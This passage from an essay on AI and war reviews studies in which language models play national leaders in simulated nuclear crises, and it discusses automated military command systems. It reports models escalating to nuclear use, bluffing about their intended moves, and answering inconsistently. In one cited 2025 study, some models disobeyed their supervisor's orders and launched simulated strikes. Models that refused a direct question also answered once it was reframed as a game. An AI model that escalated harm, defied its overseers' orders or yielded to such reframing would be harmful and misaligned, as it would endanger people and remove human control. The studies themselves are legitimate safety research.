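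Two readers objected in comments on the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. One doubted that either humans or AIs would act as a single side. Goldstein replied that one powerful AI, or several acting together, would be enough for his argument. The other argued that an AI might be more like an earthquake than a rival, and that nobody can negotiate with an earthquake. That objection matters less for wars between superintelligences, which could probably negotiate with one another even if they ignored people.

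### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how current AI systems behave in international crises by asking language models to play national leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated eight countries, all run by copies of the same model. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes.

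All five models escalated in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to build up their weapons and, in rare cases, used nuclear ones. Some justified this as deterrence or a way to strike first.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reply that users can greatly reduce this tendency. They repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before each move lowered its average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76 and reduced the share of simulations with nuclear actions from about six in ten to none. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the average score to 3.33.

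A country may hesitate to give its AI such instructions if it expects a rival to exploit them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When a deadline meant certain defeat, it became much more aggressive and won six of eight games.

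At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Fought a full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic nuclear war, and only once. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and this took GPT-5.2 to the same level twice. The opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. A nuclear threat or attack led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

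Using the same model on both sides did not guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played a different scenario for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. Copies may be able to cooperate because they reason alike, but these games suggest they can also fight if people give them opposing roles.

Models look much more cautious when they answer separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

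GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Game length explains only part of the difference, because a longer game gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If GPT-5.2 had an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would have used them in about 28% of games, but it used them in 64%. The rest of the difference could be due to the opponent's behavior, the deadlines or the way Payne wrote the scenarios.

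The answers in Jensen and colleagues' study were also inconsistent. When they asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A rival would find such a system hard to predict, and that uncertainty can prevent a bargain. The models chose nuclear threats or attacks 31% of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States.

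A model's response to a question about launching a nuclear strike can depend on the language it reasons in and how the question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

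This makes it risky to infer real behavior from role-play. A model may be imitating the Cold War strategists and thrillers in its training data, or trying to win. The results also depend on which answers the models can choose. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. The models in these studies are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, and they were playing countries rather than pursuing their own goals. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how AI would advise governments than about whether superintelligences would fight each other.

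Role-play could still reveal dangers that matter for military use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. It warns that no method exists to verify that an advanced AI will not escalate a conflict, so two countries could sign an arms control treaty and then rely on AI systems whose decisions neither could predict.

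### Opposing command systems

Militaries have been automating parts of command for years. The peace and security scholar Michael Klare warned about this in Truthdig's *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI*. He was writing after the Pentagon requested $1.4 billion in its 2024 budget for a network called JADC2, which is meant to collect data from many sensors and use AI to identify targets and recommend weapons. In a 2020 test in Arizona, sensors found simulated enemy forces, computers in Washington state processed the data, and artillery in Arizona received orders to fire, reportedly all within 20 seconds.

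Klare worries most about what could happen when such systems face each other. Russia opened a national command center in 2014 to assess threats and advise senior officers, and China is reportedly developing an AI-enabled network of its own. Klare imagines a clash near Taiwan in which the American system orders attacks on bases in China, China strikes back, and the American system responds with tactical nuclear weapons. He quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that automated forces could "become trapped in a cascade of escalating engagements".

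Klare's scenario requires people to let a machine order a nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep humans in control, especially one that was losing ground to its rivals. They note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation.

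The pledges also don't cover the advice that leaders receive. A president may make the final decision but have only minutes to choose from options that an AI has prepared based on its interpretation of what the enemy's AI is doing. In such a crisis, a false alarm could lead one side to attack the other.

Klare cites a US commission on AI and national security that recommended "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop machines from escalating a conflict without human involvement. They could work like the trading pause that helped end the flash crash. But a military that stopped alone would risk losing the battle, so rivals would have to agree on the tripwires in advance and be able to check that the other side had installed them.
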